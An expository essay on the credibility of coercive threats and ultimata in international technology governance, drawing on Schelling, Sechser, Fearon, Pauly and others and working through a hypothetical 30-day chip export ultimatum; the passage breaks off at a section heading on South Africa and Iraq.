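# The Credibility of Coercive Demands in International Technology Governance

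## Coercion and the parts of an ultimatum

Governments often want to change how people build, sell or use a technology in places where their own laws do not apply. They can negotiate, pay for cooperation, or try to persuade another government with evidence of a danger. They can also threaten to cut off a country's supply of advanced chips, shut a company out of a large market, or bomb a plant. Scholars of international relations call the use of such threats coercion. They developed most of their ideas about it from disputes over land and nuclear weapons, and the vocabulary applies fairly well to newer technologies, including artificial intelligence, though the statistics apply less well.

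### Coercion, persuasion and brute force

Coercion means using threats, or limited harm with the prospect of more, to make another party, the target, choose what the coercer wants. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly, 2025) points out that this is ordinary. A library coerces its readers by charging late fees, and "you can't park there" usually means that you will be fined if you do.

A government can persuade its neighbour that a reactor design is unsafe, or it can coerce the neighbour by threatening sanctions if it keeps the reactor. Persuasion changes the neighbour's opinion of the reactor, while coercion changes the consequences of keeping it. Brute force takes the decision away from the target. In 1990 the United States demanded that Iraq leave Kuwait, Saddam Hussein refused, and the American-led coalition drove his army out. The coercion failed, even though the coalition got what it had demanded.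 *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011), a dataset of military threats between states, therefore records two outcomes for each case: whether the target complied of its own accord, and whether the threatening state later imposed its terms by force.

Violence can still be coercive when its purpose is to influence a decision. *Optimal Compellence*, a paper on the theory of such threats, quotes the economist Thomas Schelling as saying that the political target of the Hiroshima bomb was "the survivors in Tokyo". George and Simons, in *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy* (1994), describe a much more limited use of force, which they call "exemplary", that is just enough to show that more could follow. Their smallest example is President Kennedy's order in April 1961 that American "civilian advisers" in Laos put on their uniforms.

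Because coercion depends on a choice, the target has to believe both that refusal will probably bring the punishment and that compliance will probably avert it. Scholars call the first belief "threat credibility" and the promise behind the second belief "assurance."

### Deterrence and compellence

Schelling divided coercive threats into deterrent and compellent ones. A coercer uses a deterrent threat to stop the target from starting something, such as a nuclear test, and a compellent threat to make the target do something or stop something it is already doing, such as enriching uranium. Nearly every demand to reform a technology or close a programme is compellent.

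The line between deterrence and compellence can blur because the parties may disagree about what the existing situation is. American threats against China in the 1950s looked deterrent to Washington, which wanted to protect Taiwan. The political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Stein argued that the same threats looked compellent to Beijing, since they forced China to live with a divided country. To settle such cases, Sechser counts a threat as compellent only if compliance would change the material situation. He therefore excludes Zhou Enlai's 1950 warning to the United States not to cross into North Korea, because Washington had approved the crossing but its troops had not yet moved.

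Most scholars think compellence is harder than deterrence, and Sechser collects four explanations:

- Schelling thought that compellent threats were less believable because the coercer has to make the first move. A deterrer can wait.
- Barry Posen argued that giving in to a compellent threat invites the coercer to come back for more, while heeding a deterrent threat gives nothing away.
- Robert Art stressed humiliation. A government that visibly reverses itself under pressure suffers a public loss of honour.
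- Psychologists find that people resist losing what they have more strongly than they pursue equivalent gains, and compellence usually demands a loss.

Compellent threats also appear to succeed less often than deterrent ones. Sechser finds full compliance with 41.4 percent of compellent threats, while two deterrence studies he cites, by Paul Huth and Vesna Danilovic, found success rates of roughly 59 and 50 percent. He rightly treats the comparison as tentative. Both deterrence studies cover only threats made to protect another country, and Danilovic's covers only those among great powers. Deterrence successes are also hard to verify, because when nothing happens, the target may have backed down or may never have planned to act. Successful compellence is easier to verify because the target has to do something visible.

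### What makes a threat an ultimatum

George and Simons say a full ultimatum has three parts: a specific demand, a time limit for compliance, and a threat of punishment for refusal. Tim Sweijs, research director at The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, uses nearly the same list in *The Use and Utility of Ultimata in Coercive Diplomacy* (2023), but requires the punishment to be violent. This difference matters for technology, where coercers often threaten to restrict trade or market access. A government that makes a specific demand, sets a deadline, and threatens to withhold chips has issued an ultimatum under George and Simons's definition but not under Sweijs's.

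Many compellent threats lack one of the parts. Early in 1993 the Clinton administration demanded that the warring parties in Bosnia let aid through and accept a peace plan. It alluded to air strikes and called for tougher sanctions, but did not commit itself to either. George calls this the "try-and-see" version of coercive diplomacy. The deadline is the part most often missing. Schelling held that a compellent threat needs one, since a target with unlimited time can always promise to comply later. Sechser finds that explicit deadlines are rare, and attributes this to leaders' wish to keep their options open. Once a deadline passes without compliance, the coercer must decide publicly whether to carry out its threat.

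Sweijs sorts ultimata into four types. A *dictate*, in the ordinary sense of the word, is a set of terms that a much stronger party lays down without intending to bargain. A *conditional war declaration* announces that refusal will mean war; the Hague Convention of 1907 on the opening of hostilities recognised this form as a lawful warning. A *bluff* is a threat that the coercer does not intend to carry out. In a *brinkmanship* ultimatum, the coercer moves towards a disaster that both sides want to avoid and counts on the target to back down.

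In a newspaper interview that HCSS reposted, Sweijs applied the last label to the dispute over Catalan independence as it unfolded in October 2017. The Spanish government had set Catalonia's regional president, Carles Puigdemont, a series of deadlines for giving up his independence campaign. Madrid was the stronger party, and in Sweijs's reading it was using threats to win cooperation without large-scale violence. Puigdemont's government had answered each earlier deadline with delay or ambiguity, which none of the three components rules out.

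Sincere and insincere threats are hard to tell apart during a crisis. Sechser notes that Austria-Hungary's leaders wrote their July 1914 ultimatum to Serbia hoping for a refusal, which would give them a public reason for war. Other governments issue threats to test the target at little risk to themselves, and drop them when the target stands firm. He keeps both kinds of insincere threat in his data because the target had to respond without knowing which kind of threat it faced.

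### Three kinds of demand over technology

Who receives a technology demand matters as much as its wording, because the recipient may not be the party that runs the technology.

A coercer can make demands about a state's own conduct. In August 1977, after Soviet satellites photographed what looked like a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert, the United States pressed South Africa for three assurances. President Carter announced on 23 August that South Africa had given them: it had no nuclear explosives and did not intend to develop any, the site was not for nuclear testing, and no test would take place. Because the South African government controlled the programme, it was able to keep its word, whether or not it intended to.

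A coercer can also press a state over what companies on its territory do. In 2024 American officials told Japan and the Netherlands that the United States might extend its own export rules to foreign-made equipment if toolmakers such as Tokyo Electron and ASML kept supplying China's chip industry. The officials directed the threat at governments, but private firms controlled the machines, engineers and contracts. Scholars use the term triadic coercion for threats meant to make a host state act against a non-state party on its territory.

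Finally, a government can threaten a company directly, as the Pentagon did in 2026 with its ultimatum to the AI developer Anthropic over limits on the military use of its models. Here the recipient does run the technology, but how freely it can accept terms depends on its owners, its customers and often its home government.

### How often coercion works

Published success rates for coercion range from below a fifth to almost a half. Pauly takes three rates for American threats from earlier books by Barry Blechman and Stephen Kaplan (1978), George and Simons, and Robert Art (2003). Sechser's dataset covers 210 episodes from 1918 to 2001 in which one or more states made an explicit demand on another and threatened military force. Sweijs assembled 87 ultimata from 1920 to 2020. *Three articles on international economic coercion*, an Oxford thesis, estimates separate rates for sanctions and suspensions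 of foreign aid.

| Count | Threats or measures covered | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Blechman and Kaplan | American threats | 18% |
| George and Simons | American coercive diplomacy, seven cases | 29% |
| Art | American threats | 31% |
| Sechser | Military compellent threats by any state | 41.4% |
| Sechser | Those in which the coercer outspent the target militarily | 36.2% |
| Sweijs | Ultimata with a threat of violence | almost half |
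| *Three articles* | Economic sanctions, once imposed | 26% |
| *Three articles* | Aid suspensions, once imposed | 44% |

Pauly opens his book by citing the American rates and the 36 percent rate for stronger coercers as evidence that material power does not bring coercive success. Sechser's fuller figures support him. Coercers that spent less on their armed forces than their targets did succeeded in 28 of 47 cases, or 59.6 percent. States with nuclear weapons succeeded in only 6 of 33 threats against states without them, or 18.2 percent, compared with 45.8 percent in all other cases. *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser 2024) puts the success rate of nuclear compellence somewhat higher, at 30 percent.

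These are simple comparisons, and Sechser warns against inferring causes from them. Weak states may threaten only when their prospects are unusually good, and strong states may threaten more freely or demand more. Even so, the pattern fits poorly with the view that a coercer's main problem is showing that it can do harm, which nobody doubted in the case of the United States and Iraq.

The rates differ partly because the researchers counted different things. George restricts coercive diplomacy to defensive uses, which try to stop or reverse something an opponent has already begun, and calls the offensive kind blackmail. Sechser includes both, so his data contain the demands that Germany and Japan made on their neighbours in the 1930s. The number of cases also matters. With seven cases, 29 percent means two successes, and changing one verdict would move the rate by 14 percentage points. In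 an older dataset, Walter Petersen assumed that every war between states began with a failed compellent threat. He therefore counted Egypt and Syria's 1973 attack on Israel as a failed threat, though neither country had made a compellent demand beforehand.

Studies count partial success differently. Sechser records three levels of compliance but counts only full compliance as success, so a target that granted four demands out of five is recorded as a failure. Pauly records a partial concession when a government changes course enough to slow its nuclear programme significantly. Sweijs's results show how much the success rate depends on what is counted. In the 2017 interview, when he had 86 cases, he said that half of the targets had not given in to the ultimatum, which implies a success rate not far from Sechser's 41.4 percent. The coercers then turned to coercive measures or force, and states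 that issued ultimata eventually prevailed in nine cases out of ten. Escalation can also fail, as when the Netherlands issued several ultimata in Indonesia in the 1940s, followed them with military escalation, and still lost the colony once the Indonesians had international support.

An assessment of whether coercion worked can also depend on when it is made. In 1983 the CIA judged that the pressure on South Africa in 1977 had succeeded, and reported no direct sign of weapons work since. But the work had continued, and in 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told parliament that South Africa had built nuclear weapons and dismantled them.

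Some of the most successful threats never enter the records. The two datasets that scholars use most often, Militarized Interstate Disputes and International Crisis Behavior, cover events that involved some military action or a raised risk of war. Sechser points out that a threat may produce neither if the target gives way at once or if everyone ignores it. His own dataset fills part of this gap, but it includes only explicit demands, so it misses governments that take a hint and quietly change their policy. Success rates for sanctions have a similar gap. They cover only sanctions that governments imposed, so they omit cases where a company or ministry gave way when officials first mentioned sanctions. Leaving out early compliance probably pushes the recorded rates below the true ones, though nobody knows by how much.

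The counts are also of limited use for technology governance. Sechser includes only threats by states against states, and 58.8 percent of his episodes involve territory. Sweijs adds a few conflicts over secession. Neither collection covers demands on a company or purely economic threats against a state over the companies it hosts, so a government planning either cannot use these counts to estimate its odds of success.

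Sechser codes eleven variables for each episode, including the issue, the use of force and the level of compliance. None of them records whether the target government could do what the coercer demanded, or whether its domestic rivals would have honoured a promise to do it. A government may be certain that refusal will bring sanctions but have no means of controlling the laboratory it is told to restrain, in which case the threat is fully believable and achieves nothing. Or the target may doubt the threat because it reasons that a coercer gains little by punishing it for failing to do the impossible. The data therefore cannot be used to determine whether a target's inability or internal division makes a threat less believable, less effective, or both.

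## What makes a threat believable

A government may defy a demand because it doubts that the coercer will punish it, or because it would rather accept the expected punishment than comply. Only the first reason concerns threat credibility, which is the target's estimate of how likely punishment is. In *Assumption #2*, an Atlantic Council brief on American strategy, Borghard (2021) says credibility depends on whether the coercer has both the capability and the willingness to carry out the threat. She lists the amount of harm as a separate requirement, along with clear communication and reassurance that compliance will bring relief.

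Suppose complying would cost a government $3 billion and the punishment would cost it $10 billion. If the government thinks the chance of punishment is 20 percent, refusing has an expected cost of $2 billion, so it refuses. At 40 percent, the expected cost is $4 billion, so it complies. A threat's leverage is therefore roughly the probability of punishment multiplied by the harm, provided the target trusts the coercer to spare it if it complies. If compliance cost $12 billion, the target would refuse even if it were certain of punishment. Slantchev's *Military Threats*, a book built on formal models of crises, starts from the same distinction between probability and harm. The opponent must believe that the coercer is likely enough to fight, and must find fighting unpleasant enough compared with the concession.

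### Costly signals

Whether a government can carry out a threat is often visible, but whether it is willing to is harder to judge, because a bluffing government has every reason to sound sincere. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, describes two kinds of signal that a bluffer would be unwilling to send. A government can sink costs, which means incurring them before it knows how the target will respond, for instance by mobilising troops. Or it can tie its hands by arranging to suffer later if it fails to carry out the threat. The usual example is an audience cost, the harm a leader suffers at home for making a threat and then backing down.

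In Fearon's model, governments never bluff with either signal, because a government that did not intend to act would not accept the losses the signal involves. Leaders do better on average by tying their hands, but run a higher risk of war, because a leader who has made backing down more damaging may be unable to do it if the other side refuses. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on tied hands, Reiter (2025) traces the idea of tying hands to Thomas Schelling's search in the 1950s for a way to make American promises to fight for distant countries believable.

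An action such as mobilisation can make a threat believable in two ways. It costs money whatever happens next, and it improves the coercer's prospects in a war, which makes fighting more attractive compared with backing down. Slantchev concludes that military threats can work well but are rarely cheap, and that a token display is unlikely to persuade anyone.

Most signalling models assume that one side gets all of the disputed object. In *Bargaining and Signaling in International Crises*, Tarar and Leventoğlu (2008) argue that when the parties can divide it, a public commitment also changes the terms of a settlement, and this effect can outweigh the commitment's value as a signal.

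In an illustrative example, two states are dividing something worth 100 to each. The challenger would win a war with probability 60 percent, and war would cost the defender 10, so the defender would give up as much as 70 to avoid one. The defender does not know the challenger's cost of war. If that cost is 5, the challenger is highly resolved and will fight unless it gets at least 55. If it is 30, the challenger will settle for 30. Offering 55 always secures peace and leaves the defender with 45. Offering 30 leaves the defender with 70 if the challenger accepts, but a resolved challenger will fight, and war is worth only 30 to the defender. The defender will risk the low offer if it believes the chance of facing a resolved challenger is below 62.5 percent.

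Now the challenger can make a public commitment first. A resolved challenger might promise its public at least 55, but a less resolved one would gain by making the same promise, so the defender can't tell them apart. The resolved challenger can distinguish itself only by committing to more than 70, but then there is no offer both sides would accept, and they fight. A moderate commitment can still prevent a war. If both kinds of challenger commit to 45, the defender's low offer has to rise from 30 to 45, so it gains less by gambling that the challenger will accept the low offer. It now makes the safe offer of 55 whenever it puts the chance of a resolved challenger above 40 percent. The commitment works by raising the minimum a less resolved challenger will accept, even though the defender learns nothing about the challenger's resolve. Many technology demands are divisible in this way, since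 governments can bargain over how many machines a firm may export or how many sites inspectors may visit.

### Whether audiences punish empty threats

In 1994 Fearon argued that democracies should be especially good at committing themselves to carrying out their threats, because voters can remove a leader who backs down. Michael Tomz later found support for this mechanism in survey experiments. Respondents disapproved of a hypothetical president who made a threat and did not follow through, even when Tomz took their policy views into account, and many cited the president's inconsistency or lost credibility.

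Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, doubted that the public punishes leaders for broken threats outside a survey, where the question itself draws attention to the broken threat. They reviewed the crises since 1945 in which democracies threatened authoritarian states, including 54 that involved the United States, and chose the cases that seemed most favorable to the theory. For each, they compared opinion polls, parliamentary speeches and newspaper commentary from before, during and after the crisis. They found no case in which a public that opposed force punished a leader for failing to use it.

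The Suez crisis of 1956 suggests that voters do not always punish leaders for empty threats. After Egypt nationalised the canal, Britain and France gave it 12 hours to pull its forces back ten miles and accept a temporary occupation. Egypt refused. The two governments bombed its airfields, landed a small force and withdrew within weeks. In September, only 34 percent of British respondents had favoured such an ultimatum, with 49 percent against. After the ceasefire, 53 percent said they agreed with how Prime Minister Anthony Eden had handled the crisis, and his party increased its majority at the next election. Labour critics attacked him for using force, while Conservative critics had wanted more force all along.

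President Nasser, the target of the threat, was also watching British politics. His adviser Mohammed Heikal wrote that Nasser gave up his plan to go into hiding and lead a guerrilla war after he saw film of an anti-war rally in Trafalgar Square. Eden's accountability to the public made his threat less believable. This fits Kenneth Schultz's theory that a democracy's threats gain force when the opposition party supports them.

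Jimmy Carter suffered politically over the American hostages in Iran, but Snyder and Borghard think the public was judging his policy rather than his threat of force. By January 1980, 58 percent of respondents already wanted stronger action, and he did not threaten force until April. Leaders also tend to leave themselves room to retreat. Snyder and Borghard cite an older survey of twentieth-century crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who found no threat that created a commitment the leader did not already have.

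Defenders of the theory reply that leaders avoid bluffing because audience costs are high, so the historical record should seldom show leaders being punished for backing down. This point about selection is fair, but it also makes the theory hard to test. Snyder and Borghard answer that a threat cannot commit a leader unless it carries some risk, and that leaders do sometimes fail to follow through. Their cases are compatible with audience costs where the public already wanted tough action, but they are strong evidence against the stronger claim that a leader can create resolve simply by making a speech.

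The statistical evidence that democracies make more credible threats has also weakened. Downes and Sechser (2012), in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, found that the datasets behind it contain few successful democratic threats, and few threats of any kind. By their count, about 85 percent of the crises in the International Crisis Behavior dataset contain no coercive threat. They also found that democracies did no better than other states in Sechser's collection of explicit compellent threats. Some autocrats can also bind themselves to their threats. Weeks, in *Autocratic Audience Costs*, argues that much depends on whether domestic groups are able and willing to act together against a leader who backs down.

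### Present interests and past behaviour

Daryl Press argues that targets pay little attention to a coercer's record and instead ask whether it has the power to carry out the threat and enough interest in the issue to do so. *The Credibility of Power* examines how German leaders judged Britain and France during the crises of the late 1930s. If reputation mattered, the Allies' repeated retreats should have dominated the discussion, but Press found that the Germans looked at the military balance. He reached similar conclusions about how American officials assessed Soviet threats during the crises over Berlin and Cuba between 1958 and 1962. Leaders did worry about their own reputations, however. In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *The Politics of “Credibility”*, Press remarks that the leaders who ignore an enemy's past actions assume that the enemy will judge them by their past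 actions.

Jonathan Mercer had used psychology to reach a related conclusion, that a state can acquire a reputation for resolve among its adversaries but not one for weakness. People tend to explain an adversary's unwelcome behaviour by its character and its welcome behaviour by its circumstances. Observers therefore decide that an adversary that stands firm is stubborn, but that one that backs down had no choice, and so they expect nothing in particular from it next time.

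Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo argue in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) that the effect of a state's reputation should be easier to see in decisions about whom to challenge than in the crisis discussions Press studied. They reason that a state's record shapes what others believe about its interests before a crisis begins. During the crisis, officials then talk about the rival's interests without mentioning the record that shaped their beliefs.

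For example, before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, reasoned that Britain had negotiated its way out of colonial disputes since the Suez crisis of 1956, most recently in Rhodesia, and would do so again. The retreat from Suez therefore seems to have hurt Britain abroad 26 years later, even though it did Anthony Eden's party no harm at home. Someone who studied only the crisis after the invasion would have found no direct sign of this effect.

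Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo tested the argument on 2,332 militarised incidents from 1816 to 2001. For each year, they recorded whether one country started a dispute with another and whether the second country had recently yielded without using force. They gave a retreat full weight in the following year and reduced the weight by a tenth each year until it reached zero. They also controlled for military capabilities, geography, alliances and how often the second country had been in disputes.

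A country that had yielded the previous year was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not yielded for ten years. Excluding the challenger to whom it had yielded, the increase was about 60 percent, so bystanders seem to learn as well. A change of leader made no detectable difference, but the subject of the dispute mattered a lot. After yielding over territory, a country was more than fifteen times as likely to face a new territorial challenge, while yielding over something else had a much smaller effect that was not statistically significant.

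This is good evidence that backing down harms a country, but only indirect evidence about compellence. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo measured how often others picked fights with a country that had backed down, not how often they believed its demands. They accept that power and interests matter during crises. One critic who replied to them in War on the Rocks accepted that a state's record probably influences potential adversaries, and objected mainly to the idea that a state must intervene in one country to coerce another. The remaining disagreement is largely about how much a state's record in one dispute matters in others. Neither side offers much support for the strong view associated with Schelling, that weakness anywhere invites challenges everywhere.

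Leaders can also gain a reputation for resolve through their actions at home. According to *Domestic Sources of International Reputation*, an aide to the Speaker of the House reported that Soviet officials were impressed when President Reagan dismissed striking air traffic controllers in 1981. The research in *Dovish Reputation Theory*, which included survey experiments with British members of Parliament, confirmed that backing down harms a reputation for resolve. Fighting can also harm it if foreigners see that the public is tired of war.

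### Threats that leave something to chance

Some punishments, such as nuclear attack, would hurt the coercer so much that no signal could convince the target that the coercer would deliberately carry them out. Schelling's solution was for the coercer to threaten a risk of disaster instead. It might put nuclear forces on alert or move missiles forward, making an accident or uncontrolled escalation more likely, and leave the target to end the danger by giving way. Even a small risk can give the coercer a lot of leverage if the potential harm is vast. For example, a 1 percent chance of losing $1 trillion is an expected loss of $10 billion.

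If leaders used this method often and it worked, nuclear-armed states should win more of their crises. Sechser and Fuhrmann tested this with Sechser's dataset in *Standoffs*, a chapter on nuclear weapons in crisis bargaining. They treated each pair of coercer and target as a separate case, for a total of 242, and counted a case as a success only if the target complied fully and the coercer had used no military force. Nuclear-armed coercers succeeded in 10 of 49 cases, or 20 percent, compared with 32 percent for the others. After they controlled for conventional power, the stakes and other factors, the predicted rates were 29 and 41 percent, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

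Nuclear states also did not take visibly greater risks. They mobilised or made some other show of force in 78 percent of cases, compared with 74 percent for non-nuclear states. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that this is because leaders dislike giving up control and coercers seldom have enough at stake to justify it. A deterrer may be defending its survival, while a coercer usually wants territory or a change of policy.

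Sechser and Fuhrmann found some evidence against the idea that nuclear states' threats fail more often because they make harder demands. Only 51 percent of nuclear states' demands concerned territory or who should govern, compared with 72 percent for other states. American threats also failed to free the crews of the *Pueblo* in 1968 and the *Mayaguez* in 1975, although North Korea and Cambodia would have given up little of military value by releasing them. In H-Diplo's *Roundtable XI-15*, Kyle Beardsley raises what he thinks is a deeper problem. Ambitious states and those in dangerous regions are more likely to build nuclear weapons, so nuclear and non-nuclear states may differ in ways that the controls miss.

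The sample also contains only ten successes. *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, a review published by the Arms Control Association, notes that three of them were a single event, when the United States, Britain and France made Serb forces withdraw heavy artillery from around Sarajevo. The failures also count some events more than once, such as the joint demand over Kosovo in 1998, and Sechser and Fuhrmann say that counting only the main coercer in each episode changes little. All these figures record whether targets complied, not whether those that refused thought the coercer was bluffing.

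### Economic threats

Most technology threats involve trade. The Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions dataset, compiled by Clifton Morgan, Navin Bapat and Yoshiharu Kobayashi, records 1,412 cases of threatened or imposed sanctions from 1945 to 2005. Daniel Drezner found in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003) that a significant share of American attempts at economic coercion ended at the threat stage, and that these attempts produced larger concessions than those in which the United States imposed sanctions.

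Targets that believe a threat of sanctions and can comply without giving up much tend to settle early. Those that hold out until a government imposes sanctions have usually decided that they can bear them, or have misjudged that government. This pattern is therefore not a reason for governments to threaten sanctions but never impose them.

During the Suez crisis, an American economic threat worked within days. President Eisenhower sent his Treasury secretary to tell Britain that unless it stopped its operations at once, the United States would block its access to dollars from the International Monetary Fund and refuse it credit. The pound was already in trouble, and Britain and France accepted a ceasefire. The Soviet Union had meanwhile threatened missile attacks on London and Paris, so the case does not isolate the effect of the American threat, but Snyder and Borghard attribute the decision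 to it. Carrying out the threat would have hurt Britain immediately and done little harm to the United States.

A threat's credibility depends heavily on how much carrying it out would hurt the coercer. Sechser and Fuhrmann argued in an earlier article that compellent threats work better when the coercer can seize the disputed item or can carry out the threat with little harm to itself. A government cannot seize another country's technology policy, so a trade threat can meet only the second condition. When a cut-off would deprive the coercer's own firms of customers, the target can expect those firms to lobby for exemptions and delays, so it has a reason to wait.

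How a cost affects a threat's credibility depends on when the coercer pays it. In the theory of costly signals, costs make a threat more believable, and money already spent does suggest that the government is serious. But losses that will begin only when it acts give it a reason not to act. Compensating exporters in advance helps in both ways, because the government has already spent money and has reduced the opposition to going ahead. The direction of these effects is much clearer than their size, and we cannot work out from evidence about nuclear crises how many billions in lost sales would make a chip threat unbelievable.

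Audience costs may also work differently in trade. Casler and Clark (2021) note in *Trade Rage* that scholars attribute public disapproval of empty threats to dislike of either the threat itself or the retreat. Tariffs and export bans hurt domestic companies and consumers, so many people may dislike the threat itself and be relieved when the government backs down. Reputation probably carries over to trade better than audience costs do. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, writing in *War on the Rocks*, cite research that found reputational effects in economic sanctions as well as in alliances and sovereign debt.

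### A 30-day chip ultimatum

Suppose a country's firms make most of the world's advanced chips. Its president goes on television and gives another government 30 days to admit inspectors to a state-run data centre or lose all further deliveries. The exporting firms sell the target $9 billion of chips a year. Twice in the past three years, the same president has set a deadline in a tariff dispute and let it pass.

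The target's analysts would disagree first about the broadcast. Someone who follows Fearon would take it as real evidence that the threat is credible, because the president has made retreat embarrassing. Someone persuaded by Snyder and Borghard would want to know what polls show about the cut-off itself and whether the opposition supports it. If voters think the cut-off would lead to job losses, the president can probably drop it with little political damage. An analyst who had read Tarar and Leventoğlu would conclude that the president may now find it harder to settle for one inspection after promising full access.

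These scholars would also disagree about how much the missed tariff deadlines matter. Press would consider them almost irrelevant and look at how much the exporting country cares about the data centre compared with $9 billion in sales. If its leaders believe the centre is designing weapons to use against them, he would expect the target to take the threat seriously whatever happened over tariffs. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's results suggest that the missed deadlines should make the threat somewhat less credible, though the effect would be larger if they had concerned chips. Mercer would expect the target to dismiss them as the product of circumstances at the time.

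On the tenth day the exporting government spends $2 billion buying the chips that its firms had set aside for the target. This time the move makes the threat more believable on both Fearon's account and Press's. For Fearon the purchase is a sunk cost, and for Press it makes the threat less costly to carry out. The government could also try Schelling's method and let every export licence lapse automatically on day 30 unless a committee votes to renew it. That would create a risk of a cut-off even if the president lost his nerve. But the record of leaders in nuclear crises suggests that he would keep a way to intervene, and the target would look for it in the details of the licensing rules.

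Suppose that by day 20 the target thinks a cut-off is 90 percent likely, and that admitting inspectors would expose secrets worth $2 billion to it. If it has stockpiled a year's supply of chips and can find another source within the year, the cut-off might cost it only $1 billion, so it would refuse even though it believed the threat. Without the stockpile, the cut-off might cost it $6 billion, and it should admit the inspectors even if it thought the president was slightly more likely than not to be bluffing.

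## Why compliance must bring relief

In the chip example, the target without a stockpile admits inspectors because a cut-off would cost it $6 billion and inspection only $2 billion. This assumes that admitting them would prevent the cut-off. Suppose instead that the target thinks a cut-off is 90 percent likely if it refuses and 60 percent likely even if it complies, because legislators in the exporting country want one for other reasons. Refusing has an expected cost of $5.4 billion. Complying costs $2 billion for inspection plus an expected $3.6 billion from the cut-off, or $5.6 billion, so the target refuses.

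A threat's leverage is therefore the harm multiplied by the difference between the chance of punishment after refusal and the chance after compliance. Here it is 30 percent of $6 billion, or $1.8 billion. If the exporting government made a cut-off certain after refusal, but in doing so raised the chance after compliance to 80 percent, its leverage would fall to $1.2 billion. A government would have $3 billion of leverage if the target put the chance of punishment at only 60 percent after refusal and 10 percent after compliance.

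Assurance keeps that second probability low. Schelling wrote in 1966 that "the object of a threat is to give somebody a choice" (quoted in Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro 2021, *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*). The coercer need not state the assurance, since "stop or I'll shoot" already implies it. Pauly distinguishes assurance from rewards, which add a benefit, and would count lifting sanctions as ending a punishment. As an example of a threat with no assurance, he cites a senior American official who was asked in 2003 what Iran should learn from the invasion of Iraq and replied, "Take a number." Iran could have believed this threat and still not known how to respond.

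Ransomware gangs also need their victims to believe that compliance will bring relief. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the concluding chapter of Pauly's book, describes the WannaCry attack of May 2017, in which hackers linked to North Korea locked the files on 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to $600 from each victim. A week later, only about 300 victims had paid. The hackers had shown that they could do damage, but victims had little reason to think that payment would undo it. Some victims presumably had backups, or files not worth $300, so distrust can't explain every refusal.

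### The assurance dilemma

Pauly set out his theory in an article, *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don’t* (2024), and then at length in his book. It has four steps:

1. A target gives way only if it expects compliance to make punishment less likely.
2. Coercers try to make their threats more believable by building up their power, recruiting allies, writing sanctions into law or starting the punishment early.
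3. These steps can also make punishment after compliance more likely. A stronger coercer has less to fear from breaking its word, a larger coalition has more members who may want to go on punishing, and a law can take the decision to stop away from the official who is negotiating.
4. A coercer that works only on its threat can therefore end up with less leverage than it started with.

The first step is nearly true by definition, so the argument depends mostly on the third. Assurance does not always fall when threats become more believable, though Pauly sometimes writes as though it does. In the chip example, the government makes its threat more believable by buying the chips set aside for the target. This does not make a cut-off after compliance more likely, because the government would want to sell the chips after the target complied.

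Pauly argues that some coercers gain by punishing a target even after it complies. Many theorists have assumed that coercers don't need to work at assurance, because punishing is a burden they have no reason to take on once they have what they wanted. But during the *Mayaguez* crisis of 1975, Henry Kissinger argued for air strikes on Cambodia even once the captured crew were safe, as a warning to others. Pauly also points out that a coercer is rarely one person with fixed aims. A president who promises relief may need a legislature to deliver it, or may lose the next election.

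The objection is strongest when the punishment has not begun and would be expensive for the coercing country. It is weak for sanctions already in force, because the coercing country has adjusted to the lost trade, and lifting them may require a vote that exposes politicians to accusations of weakness.

Pauly identifies three ways in which even a sincere coercer may end up punishing a target that has complied, and suggests a remedy for each. The first arises when a coercer attaches several demands to one punishment. Schelling noticed that his children defied him when they saw he was "mad already". The remedy is to give each demand its own punishment, so that a partial concession brings partial relief. New disputes can still prevent that relief. In August 2023 the United States agreed to release $6 billion of frozen Iranian oil revenue in return for the release of five detainees. Iran freed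 them and the money went to Qatar, but after Hamas, which Iran supports, attacked Israel that October, Washington pressed Qatar to freeze it again.

A target may also face several coercers, and a deal with one does not bind the others. In 1757 the French general Montcalm accepted the surrender of a British garrison at Fort William Henry and let it march away. His Native allies, who had come hundreds of miles for plunder, did not accept the terms, and some attacked the retreating column. Pauly recommends winning over, restraining or shutting out anyone who both wants more than the negotiator is asking for and can punish the target independently. Coalition members who want less do not threaten the deal.

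The last problem is that a concession may reveal wrongdoing the coercer did not know about. A government that admits to a secret weapons programme, for example, gives its enemies a reason to attack. The coercer can reduce this fear of exposure by showing the target what it already knows, so that a concession reveals little more. This works only if the coercer has good intelligence.

### Power and a record of restraint

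Cebul and colleagues tested a related idea in a survey experiment. In March 2018 they asked a representative sample of 1,028 Americans to advise their government in an imaginary crisis set in 2025. China demands that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus, and threatens to harass American forces nearby if the United States refuses. Some respondents read that China had military superiority in the region, others that the United States did. All read that China had made a deal with Vietnam in 2020 over a different group of islands, but some were told that China had kept to the deal and others that it had made further demands.

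The respondents then rated how likely China was to act against American forces if the United States refused, and how likely it was to do so later even if the United States gave in. On a five-point scale, Chinese superiority made the threat more credible by about 0.40 points and the assurance less credible by about 0.18. A record of keeping the deal with Vietnam made the assurance more credible by 0.34 points, had no detectable effect on the threat's credibility, and made respondents about 13 percent less willing to resist.

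These results support the idea that power makes a coercer's promises less believable. But greater Chinese power still made respondents more willing to give way overall, because it affected the credibility of the threat more than that of the promise. Cebul and colleagues suggest that more power could have the opposite overall effect for a coercer such as the United States, whose threats everyone already believes, because it would add little to their credibility. Their experiment did not test this. It also measured fear of pressure at a later date, while Pauly is mainly concerned with punishment that continues or begins straight after compliance. The respondents were members of the public playing the role of advisers, although a subset chosen to resemble policymakers gave similar answers.

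### South Africa and Iraq

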